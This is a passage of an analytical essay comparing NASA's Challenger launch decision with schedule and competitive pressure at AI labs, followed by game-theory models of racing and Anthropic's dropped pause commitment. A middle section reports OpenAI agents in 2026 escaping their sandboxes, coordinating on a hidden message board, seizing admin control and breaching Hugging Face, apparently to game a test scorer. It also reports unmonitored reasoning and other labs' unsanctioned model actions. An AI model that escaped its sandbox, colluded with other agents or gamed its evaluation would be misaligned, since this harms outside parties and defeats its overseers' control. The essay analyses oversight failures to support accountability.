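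Vaughan describes power at work in Marshall's angry challenges, in a Thiokol administrator who took charge although he knew little about the technology, and in people with useful information who kept quiet because of their rank. But she treats power as one cause among several, and one detail supports her. While Thiokol's managers were off the line, people at the other two sites believed the launch was about to be canceled, and the top decision maker at Marshall was listing the people he would have to call to stop it.

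Thiokol's managers could not have known that, but it means they probably could have stopped the launch by repeating their first recommendation. Marshall had pushed them hard but left them a choice, and they seem to have created some of the pressure themselves by guessing what their customer would insist on. This weakens their excuse, because people should at least check that a demand is being made before they give in to it.

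### Managers who had heard the warning

The philosopher Robert Allinson attacks Vaughan's book in his review *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998). He argues that calling the launch a mistake makes it sound trivial and masks the accountability of the people who decided to launch. Thiokol's engineers had objected, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, had said that because of ice it could not assure a safe flight. Allinson says that nobody can ever prove a launch is completely unsafe, so the people who want to risk lives have to show that it is safe enough.

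Vaughan argued in her book that the burden of proof moved to Thiokol because the company had changed its position. Yet she also thinks, with hindsight, that the engineers' concern should have been enough to stop the launch. So she and Allinson largely agree about what the managers should have done, but disagree about how much to blame them for not seeing it.

Suppose the delivery driver speeds past the school because she believes it is closed for the holidays. Her belief is a reasonable excuse until a parent flags her down and says children are inside. If she then asks him to prove it, and speeds on when he can't, she may still sincerely believe the school is empty. But her sincerity now excuses her much less, because she could easily have slowed down while she checked.

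The managers based their confidence on the threefold safety margin they had calculated for the first ring. Allinson answers with an example from Feynman. Suppose engineers build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, and under the expected load a beam cracks a third of the way through. The bridge is still standing, but it does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. Likewise, nobody had designed the rings to burn. The managers could have seen this without new data. But for years Thiokol's engineers had used reasoning similar to the managers', which makes it harder to blame the managers alone.

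Vaughan rejected Feynman's other comparison, with Russian roulette, in the chapter she largely wrote for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). A person playing Russian roulette knows that he may be about to die, whereas NASA's staff judged each flight safe. This reply is fair for most of the earlier launches but is weaker for Challenger's last one, because by then engineers had said that the flight should wait.

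Allinson also attacks the defense that the managers broke no rules. He allows that the rules may not have obliged them to report the dispute to senior officials, but says that an urgent danger can require more than the rules do. He goes too far when he compares Vaughan's reasoning with a defense of Nazi officials, because those officials knew they were taking part in murder, whereas NASA's managers expected the crew to come home. But his narrower point is sound, since the rules allowed Mulloy to keep the dispute from his superiors but didn't stop him from reporting it.

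His charge that Vaughan turns people into cogs is less convincing. It rests on her remark that the decision was unlikely to have "been otherwise", given the culture the participants shared. But a choice can be predictable and still free, as when an honest cashier doesn't steal from the till. Vaughan later compared the two shuttle accidents and wrote that because their causes were systemic and not random, both "might have been prevented".

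Allinson's most serious point may be that nobody told the astronauts. A representative of their office testified to the Rogers Commission, "We were not aware of any concern with the O-rings". Even if the managers honestly thought the risk acceptable, the crew were the ones taking it and had a claim to decide for themselves. NASA's headquarters had known for months about the trouble with the O-ring joint, which weakens the possible reply that no crew could hear about all of the shuttle's some 60 million parts. NASA's leaders were at least as much at fault here as the managers at Marshall.

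Some ethicists put the main duty on engineers instead. Dekker and Nyce describe a 2004 analysis of the shuttle accidents by Feldman, who wanted engineers to speak up about possible harm and professional bodies to punish those who don't, if necessary by taking away their licenses. Dekker and Nyce object that telling people to speak up doesn't change who has power. Boisjoly's experience supports their objection. He had spoken up for months, and again the night before the launch, but other people made the decision.

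### What the Columbia board said, and what happened to the managers

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held both individuals and institutions accountable. It said its focus on context did not excuse anyone, because individuals "always must assume responsibility for their actions". But it also said NASA could not solve its problems through "retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel", and it told the White House and Congress to recognize the part their decisions had played. These passages come from Vaughan's chapter, so she evidently saw no conflict between a structural explanation and individual responsibility. The passages don't establish how much blame each person deserves.

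After Challenger, the public blame fell mainly on Marshall's middle managers. Vaughan summarizes the response as fixing the technology, replacing the responsible individuals and tightening the rules for decisions. The people who had made the political bargains and set the goals largely escaped attention. NASA did make at least one early change near the top, naming Richard Truly head of its space flight office on February 20, 1986, about three weeks after the accident. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan treats this sequence as a ritual that follows every disaster, in which officials investigate, assign blame and announce corrections.

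### When the structural account would excuse

The structural account completely excuses someone only if he was honestly ignorant of the danger, had no part in setting the pressure, and had no power to change it.

Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* describes an accident in which some of the people involved probably met all three conditions. In 2000 an Alaska Airlines jet crashed into the Pacific after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators gradually stretched the interval, and by 1996 the airline was greasing the mechanism about every 2,550 hours. Each extension was small, and Dekker calls the result "normal people doing normal work". A mechanic who greased the screw properly and on schedule would have had no reason to expect a crash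 and no say in the interval.

Few of NASA's decision-makers can be judged as favorably. Thomas, the launch director, had the power to stop Challenger but never heard about the dispute over the O-rings, so his ignorance is a good excuse for that launch. The managers who took part in the conference had heard the warning, but pressure and years of successful flights help explain why it seemed weak to them, which partly excuses them. Columbia's managers have a weaker claim to ignorance, because they could have learned more by approving the engineers' request for images of the wing, and they turned it down.

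Marshall's managers did not set the national flight rate, so they can say that much of the pressure came from above. But they passed it on to Thiokol when they objected so strongly to a temperature limit. Mulloy, one of those managers, could not have cut the program to six flights a year, but he also had the power to delay one launch, as NASA had already done that day because of the wind.

Boisjoly knew about the danger and so fails the first condition, but he doesn't need an excuse, since he used what little power he had to try to stop the launch. Beggs may have known very little about the seals, which would help excuse him for the joint's failure. But it would not excuse him for the schedule, because he had pushed for more flights and had the authority to ask for fewer.

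## How competition reached safety decisions at AI labs

At NASA, the schedule affected safety mainly by changing what managers accepted as proof of danger. Competition's effect on decisions at AI labs is harder to show because no public inquiry has examined a lab as closely as the Rogers Commission examined NASA. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous employees who spoke to reporters and from the labs' own accounts of their accidents. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems months after two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring.

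### Shorter safety tests in 2024 and 2025

Complaints that OpenAI hurries its safety work go back further than that. Before a frontier lab releases a model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computers. These tests take time and come late in development, when the launch date may already be set.

In 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. In July, the Washington Post reported complaints about the model's safety review. The Verge's *Openai safety concerns agi* (2024) summarized the company's somewhat inconsistent answers to the Post. A spokesperson said the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety. An anonymous representative acknowledged that OpenAI had squeezed the review into a single week and said this was "just not the best way to do it".

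In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its newest models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

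OpenAI's answer could be right, since a week of automated testing may find more than a month of testing by hand. The GPT-4o case is stronger evidence than the figures for o3, because OpenAI itself admitted that the short review was a mistake. Together, the reports make it likely that competitive pressure shortened a safety procedure. They don't show that a longer procedure would have caught anything, although people suing OpenAI over rushed testing argue that it would have.

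### The emails and the warning signs

The 2026 case involved agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Some months before July, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. Reporters at The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard reprinted their account in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

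*OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a longer summary of the Times report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that employees raised such concerns for months, and that each time the company ignored them or acted too slowly. The employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognizes that it needs to move faster. In the reply as 凤凰网 reports it, he did not dispute the emails.

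OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to isolate them from other systems. On May 8, an agent that needed files from the internet to finish a training task tried and failed to get out of its sandbox. On May 26, other agents succeeded. By then, agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately were also leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May.

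On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test, which were using their message board to help them move through the network. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test.

A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared service. On July 5 investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, according to OpenAI's technical report. The leaders who handled the incident did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

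The agents were back on the internet the next day. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, later counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They were apparently trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

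Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on July 16 Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. It did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, after another alarm. OpenAI later wrote in a blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in a technical report published the same day it wrote "could have". The blog post's wording comes close to admitting fault, whereas "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible.

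### What OpenAI paused afterwards

OpenAI stopped the test on July 20, and within five days it had stopped all work with the research model that led the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

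In August, OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra, its next major model, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra had played no part in the attack.

The slowdown was brief. OpenAI launched Astra in September and added two smaller models within weeks, a pace that Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called "breakneck". On September 20 an agent got onto the internet again during training. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, noted that OpenAI's upgrades since July had not been enough. This time OpenAI paused all training and testing of its most capable models, and any other work in which they used tools, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation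 of top AI models after agent bypasses* (2026). Eight days later it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

These decisions show that OpenAI could move its dates once it took a danger seriously. So could NASA, which called off a launch because of crosswinds hours before the argument about the O-rings. In both organizations, schedule pressure seems to have done its harm earlier, while the warnings still looked minor. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that in August, after OpenAI's accident, a senior executive also moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

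### Did a release date cause the breach?

Blaming competition for the breach requires showing that poor monitoring allowed it, that the release date caused the poor monitoring, and that pressure from rivals led to that date. The evidence gets weaker at each step.

Poor monitoring clearly mattered. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and ran it on many training runs but not on the tests that led to the attack. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved that version with hindsight, so the spring version might have done worse. The estimate is still awkward for OpenAI, because the two employees had asked for better monitoring during tests.

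The executives' reply to the emails is the best evidence that the release date was an obstacle, but Business Standard and 凤凰网 each report it in a single sentence. The executives may also have said that they thought the monitoring was good enough, in which case the date was only one of their reasons. It's unclear which models the emails were about. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so its testing can't have been rushed to meet a release date of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by late August, played a smaller part. A deadline for one model can still leave less time and attention for testing another, but nobody has shown that this happened.

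OpenAI explains the gap in monitoring differently, saying it concentrated on training runs and the models its own staff were using because it thought those carried the most risk. It also deliberately ran the tests with weaker safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a good reason to switch off a filter that blocks hacking, since the filter would spoil the result, but not a good reason to leave the tests unmonitored, because software that only reads a model's reasoning doesn't make the model perform worse.

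Computing power may be part of the answer. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, and a lab trying to keep up with rivals wants that computing power for research. Competition could therefore have limited monitoring without any executive mentioning a deadline, much as NASA's flight rate made it hard even to consider grounding the shuttle.

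Most of the evidence that competition caused the rush concerns OpenAI's general attitude. Five people told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board for years that the company protected its secrets poorly. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". These accounts support the Times report because they come from a second news organization and describe the same priorities. But they are about spies and leaks, not models escaping from tests, and DePue was giving his opinion of the industry.

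Warnings can also fail for reasons that have little to do with speed. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. According to 凤凰网, Stuckey wrote in a shared chat channel that it was pathetic for the researchers to go to such lengths to prove their point. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. He may have been short of time, or he may just have been annoyed. Joshua Saxe, who works at another security company, mentioned both OpenAI's extremely fast growth and its focus on beating competitors. A company growing that fast will probably have immature security even if its managers are in no hurry.

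### What would settle the question

Dated copies of the emails would help a great deal, especially compared with OpenAI's release calendar. The case for blaming the deadline would be strong if an executive had agreed that monitoring was inadequate, had people who could fix it, and postponed the fix to keep a launch date. It would be stronger still if OpenAI had monitored models more closely when they had no launch date. But the research prototype had no launch date, and OpenAI's software wasn't monitoring its tests either, which counts against that idea. An investigator would also need to know the reason for the launch date before blaming competition in particular. A message moving a launch forward because Google was about to announce something would be good evidence of competition. A date chosen to suit OpenAI's own sales plans would point to ordinary production pressure.

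The decision to restart testing on July 7 deserves the same scrutiny. Staff restarted the tests within about two days of finding that agents had taken over an internal service. They may have been rushing to meet a date, or they may have believed they had fixed the problem, as engineers often do after closing the hole they know about. Records of who approved the restart and what else that person considered could distinguish between these explanations.

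Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have done this work yet. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only July 7 to July 13, which leaves out the emails and the decision on June 27, and their report is about how the agents behaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's later call for deeper independent investigations, but METR wants investigators to trace a model's behavior to its training data, not to question managers. State prosecutors may get further. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and others have asked the company to preserve internal documents.

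### Similar incidents at other labs

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also reported that their models got into outside systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models did not have to escape, because staff had accidentally given them internet access. This seems to have been a simple mistake in setting up the test.

If several labs had the same kind of accident in the same year, one company's deadline is unlikely to be the whole explanation. One shared cause is that the models had become better at hacking than the sandboxes' builders expected. Models also misbehaved at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no products to launch and so no launch date that could explain it. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI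 models in its own cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, the labs are also all competing with one another. Tired or hurried engineers make more mistakes when they set up a test, as NASA learned when fatigue contributed to the loss of liquid oxygen before a planned launch. A lab in a hurry may also train a model in ways that reward cheating and not take the time to correct it. So a misconfiguration is compatible with competitive pressure but isn't evidence of it. No equivalent of the OpenAI emails is known for Anthropic, Google or Meta.

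OpenAI's record looks worse than its rivals'. 凤凰网 reports about a dozen incidents in which its systems broke into other organizations or tried to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and longtime critic of the company, blamed poor security and careless training. He said the problem was in a sense specific to OpenAI, but added that the other companies are not much better. If he is right, competition alone can't explain the difference, because OpenAI's rivals face it too.

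### NASA and the labs compared

The table sets the Challenger launch beside OpenAI's breach, with the public statements of lab leaders in general added where they matter.

| | NASA, Challenger | AI labs, mainly OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | The White House and Congress wanted frequent, cheap flights, and NASA had promised them | Rival labs, investors and the company's own release plans |
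| Who set the date | NASA | OpenAI |
| Warnings | Years of damaged O-rings, and engineers who advised waiting the night before | Emails months earlier, then signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5 |
| What leaders knew of the danger | Vaughan holds that they believed the launch was acceptably safe | They say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe; what they thought of these tests is unclear |
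| Who bore the risk | Seven astronauts, who had not heard about the O-rings | Hugging Face, its users and others outside the lab |
| Who could stop | Managers at Thiokol and Marshall, and the launch director | Executives and on-call staff, under unclear rules |

OpenAI itself diagnosed the rules as unclear, and after the breach it promised to clarify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. It already had a board safety committee, which The Verge's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* (2024) described as able to block model releases. But the agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so blocking a release would not have helped.

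OpenAI's staff also seem to have faced the burden of proof that Lund and Boisjoly complained about. On June 27 the test went on because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI's new rules put the burden back on the people who want to go ahead. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The weeks before the breach only partly fit Vaughan's pattern of normalization of deviance. At NASA, the same people studied the damaged O-rings for years and persuaded themselves to accept the damage. OpenAI's warnings came within about seven weeks, and the leaders who responded in July did not understand the message board that another team had noticed in May. They were more like Thomas, the launch director who never heard about the O-rings. The June 27 decision is closer to Vaughan's pattern, since the staff knew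 roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue.

NASA and the AI labs differ most in what their leaders say about the danger. NASA's managers told each other and the public that the shuttle was safe to fly, and Vaughan's evidence suggests they believed it. Leaders at the labs say nearly the opposite. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

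These statements do not prove that anyone expected the July attack. Pachocki wrote after it, when the problem was much easier to see, and Hubinger works for a different company. A person can believe that AI may one day be catastrophic and still think this week's test is safe, just as NASA's managers knew spaceflight was dangerous and still thought the joint would hold. OpenAI's leaders may therefore have some claim to ignorance about the July attack, depending on what they learned from the emails.

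But lab leaders can't claim as strongly as NASA's managers could that pressure hid the danger from them. Before Challenger, NASA's managers had calculated a safety margin, and though the reasoning was bad, it gave them a reason to discount the warning. Lab leaders who already say that the technology could escape human control have less reason to be surprised when a colleague reports that nobody is properly watching it. For decisions since July, they can hardly claim ignorance. If they keep going at a speed that they themselves call unsafe, they can't excuse it by saying that pressure hid the danger. They have to argue that they would have lost too much by slowing down, or that slowing down would have done no good.

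## Whether one lab can hold back alone

Executives who know the danger can still argue that they had no acceptable alternative, because slowing down while rivals raced would have harmed their company too much. This is an argument against unilateral restraint, or holding back without any promise that rivals will do the same. Researchers have built simple models of this choice, and the results depend heavily on what they assume about the rivals. Labs have also held back a few times since 2025, which gives some idea of how much a lab loses by doing so.

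### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The table puts invented numbers on the prisoner's dilemma, giving the lab's score first and its rival's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival slows, the lab gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the lab gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better either way, so both labs race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

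In the assurance game, or stag hunt, a lab prefers restraint as long as its rival is restrained too. Perhaps its leaders think that a system built in a hurry could kill everyone, including them, and that being first isn't worth that risk if no rival is racing. Only the score for racing alone changes, from 5 to 2.

| Assurance game | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
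| **Lab races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival races, the lab still does better by racing too. But if the rival slows down, the lab now gets 3 by slowing down and only 2 by racing. With these numbers, it should slow down if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do so.

Whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how bad they think it would be. Suppose one of two labs assigns a value of 0 to both holding back, 1 to winning the race safely, and −19 to a catastrophe. If racing alone carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0, the same as if both held back. At any higher risk, the lab would prefer that both hold back. Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone. An executive who shares that estimate and still calls the race a prisoner's dilemma must think that winning would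 be extraordinarily good, or that his own lab would run a much smaller risk than the others.

A lab that is sure its rivals will race does better by racing too, in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, so the assurance game doesn't show that a lab should slow down alone. But the rivals' intentions matter in an assurance game, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, so a lab that says it can't slow down has to show why it doesn't trust the others to slow down. Its case is weak if it has never tried to find out whether they would.

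### A race in which safety costs speed

Labs can choose how careful to be, not only whether to race or slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

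A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which is how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. How careful can the leader be and still win? Let *s* be the leader's safety level, *d* its lead over the next team, and *e* the enmity.

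- The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. Its AI would then work with a probability just under *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth about that much to it.
- If the second team lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*. Letting the leader win is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- Overtaking doesn't pay as long as *s* − *d* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*). This simplifies to *s* being no greater than *d*/*e*.

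The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The results for a lead of 0.2 are below.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

If the leader in the middle row chose a slightly safer level of 0.5, the second team would overtake it. The second team could then win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better for it than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win.

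The technology and the lead are the same in every row. An executive in the top row could truthfully say that competition keeps his team from being safer, yet most of the 80% risk would disappear if the teams minded losing less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams can reduce this enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A lab that says the race forces it to take risks should therefore be able to say what it has done to make its rivals less afraid of losing.

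One team may not be able to do much about enmity, however. In the calculation above, the trailing team's enmity limits the leader, so the leader gains no freedom just by caring less about winning. Enmity can also be reasonable, since someone who believes, as Amodei writes, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first can't simply decide to care less who wins. It is harder to see why one American lab should regard another's success as close to a disaster.

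The chance of disaster also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to about 67% if every team knows every team's capability. With five teams, the figures are 80% and about 83%. Knowledge raises the risk because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. AI labs publish their models' test scores, so they know roughly how close their rivals are.

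### What happens if the leader refuses to cut corners

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level. They don't consider a leader that commits to total safety whatever the others do, but their assumptions imply what would happen.

In a race between two teams, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the second team can win at a safety level just under 0.8 if the leader stays at 1. The second team has no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 20%. The leader loses the race, which it regards as no better than a disaster, but everyone else is much safer.

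If there is also a third team, 0.05 behind the second, then when the leader holds back, the second team still has to compete with the third, and its lead is only 0.05. It therefore cuts its safety level to 0.05. The chance of disaster rises to 95%, so in this case the leader's restraint has made things worse.

This second case is the one Anthropic fears when it says that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is strong with several careless rivals close behind but weak with only one. The second case probably fits AI better than the two-team case, since Google, OpenAI and others would keep competing with one another if Anthropic stopped. But the model exaggerates the danger of leaving the race because it assumes that safety always slows development and that a company that falls behind loses all its influence. It also leaves out regulators and public reaction,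 which might restrain the companies still racing.

### Racing at a loss

A newer model makes holding back alone look more promising. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed when there are more firms.

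UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports their finding that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. The competitors presumably slow down because a firm gains less from hurrying when the others are slower.

The commitment has to be credible, though. A rival might relax if it saw that a company had moved staff and computers to safety work, or had signed a contract that would make it expensive to speed up again. It won't relax because of a press release or a policy the company can rewrite next year.

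In the same model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

An example with invented numbers shows why a firm might stay in a race even when the winner's expected score is negative. Five equally matched firms are racing, and there is a 40% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. A firm scores 10 for winning safely, 0 for losing safely and −30 for a catastrophe. The winner's expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. A firm that drops out faces the same risk of catastrophe but cannot win, so its expected score is −12. A firm that stays in has a one-in-five chance of winning, which raises its expected score to −10.8.

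This reasoning assumes that dropping out would not make a catastrophe less likely. If it cut the chance from 40% to below 36%, the firm would be better off leaving. The 36% figure also assumes that the firm counts only the harm to itself. If it counted the harm to everyone else too, and scored a catastrophe at −3,000, cutting the chance by 0.04 percentage points would be enough to make leaving the better choice. The model explains how sensible people can keep racing when they expect the race to end badly, but it doesn't excuse them, because they keep going partly by leaving most of the victims out of the calculation.

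States may be caught in the same way. According to standard theory, investors who face great uncertainty usually do well to wait. Yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain this with a model in which each side moves early to avoid being beaten.

### Whether racing pays at all

These models all assume there is a prize for being first. Katja Grace, who has long argued that AI development may not be an arms race, questions that assumption. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she imagines chess champions who mistakenly play aggressive chess at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, the fact that many people are building AI very fast doesn't prove that doing so is good for them. The title compares AI to wooden horses that might contain treasure or soldiers.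 Nobody has checked which, but several cities are hurrying to drag the horses through their own gates because each fears an enemy will get the treasure first.

Grace adds that the difference matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others, and to justify not trying to persuade rivals to slow down. Both arguments hold only if the incentives are real, and the labs' belief in them isn't enough.

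The AI company with the best model wins customers and investors this year, whatever superintelligence brings later. This advantage supports a smaller claim than the one executives usually make. Losing customers is an ordinary business cost, and a company that cites it can't also claim the excuse of someone who acted to prevent a disaster.

Even if racing is a lab's best option, it may not be the only acceptable one. The models calculate which choice best serves each team's own goals, but whether a lab has an acceptable alternative depends on what other people can reasonably expect it to give up. If a drug company finds that its new pill may damage the heart, we expect it to stop selling the pill, even if a competitor will take its customers with a similar one. Whether we can expect a lab to hold back therefore depends heavily on how much it would lose, which can't be calculated from the models.

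### Anthropic's promise to pause

For more than two years, Anthropic had a written promise to hold back even if other labs did not. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. As GovAI explains, Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

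Anthropic dropped that commitment in its February 2026 rewrite. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that a board member wrote that the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

In a blog post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

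- The capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended.
- The political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly.
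- One company might find the safeguards for future models impossible to build alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable national hacking agencies is "currently not possible" and will probably require government help.

Competition explains only part of this. A company with no rivals would face equally ambiguous tests and couldn't build the strongest security by itself either, but it could wait until the tests improved and help arrived. A company that waits while others continue will lose ground to them, which helps explain why Anthropic gave up its promise to wait rather than accept a long delay. Kaplan's remark is unusually direct evidence that competition changed a safety decision.

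It's weaker evidence that Anthropic had no acceptable alternative. Anthropic wrote in the same blog post that it put its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place alone, in May 2025, and that the burden on its operations was reasonable. The burden was therefore not yet unbearable when Anthropic changed the policy. It expected future safeguards to be far more burdensome, and made the change before it had to choose between building them and stopping.

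That forecast may well be right, and GovAI had a point when it preferred honesty to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. But the company also lost a way to bind itself. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to change his mind when he heard the sirens, and a promise to pause is useful for the same reason. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, credible commitment slows rivals, but Anthropic's promise does not seem to have had that effect. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, but that is not the same as slowing down. They may also have doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the rewrite suggests they would have been right.

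Anthropic kept some conditional promises in its new policy. It commits to delay when it has a clear lead, and an appendix adds a second promise. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it can. If a competitor merely adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly copy, the company promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. The appendix remains in the July 2026 edition.

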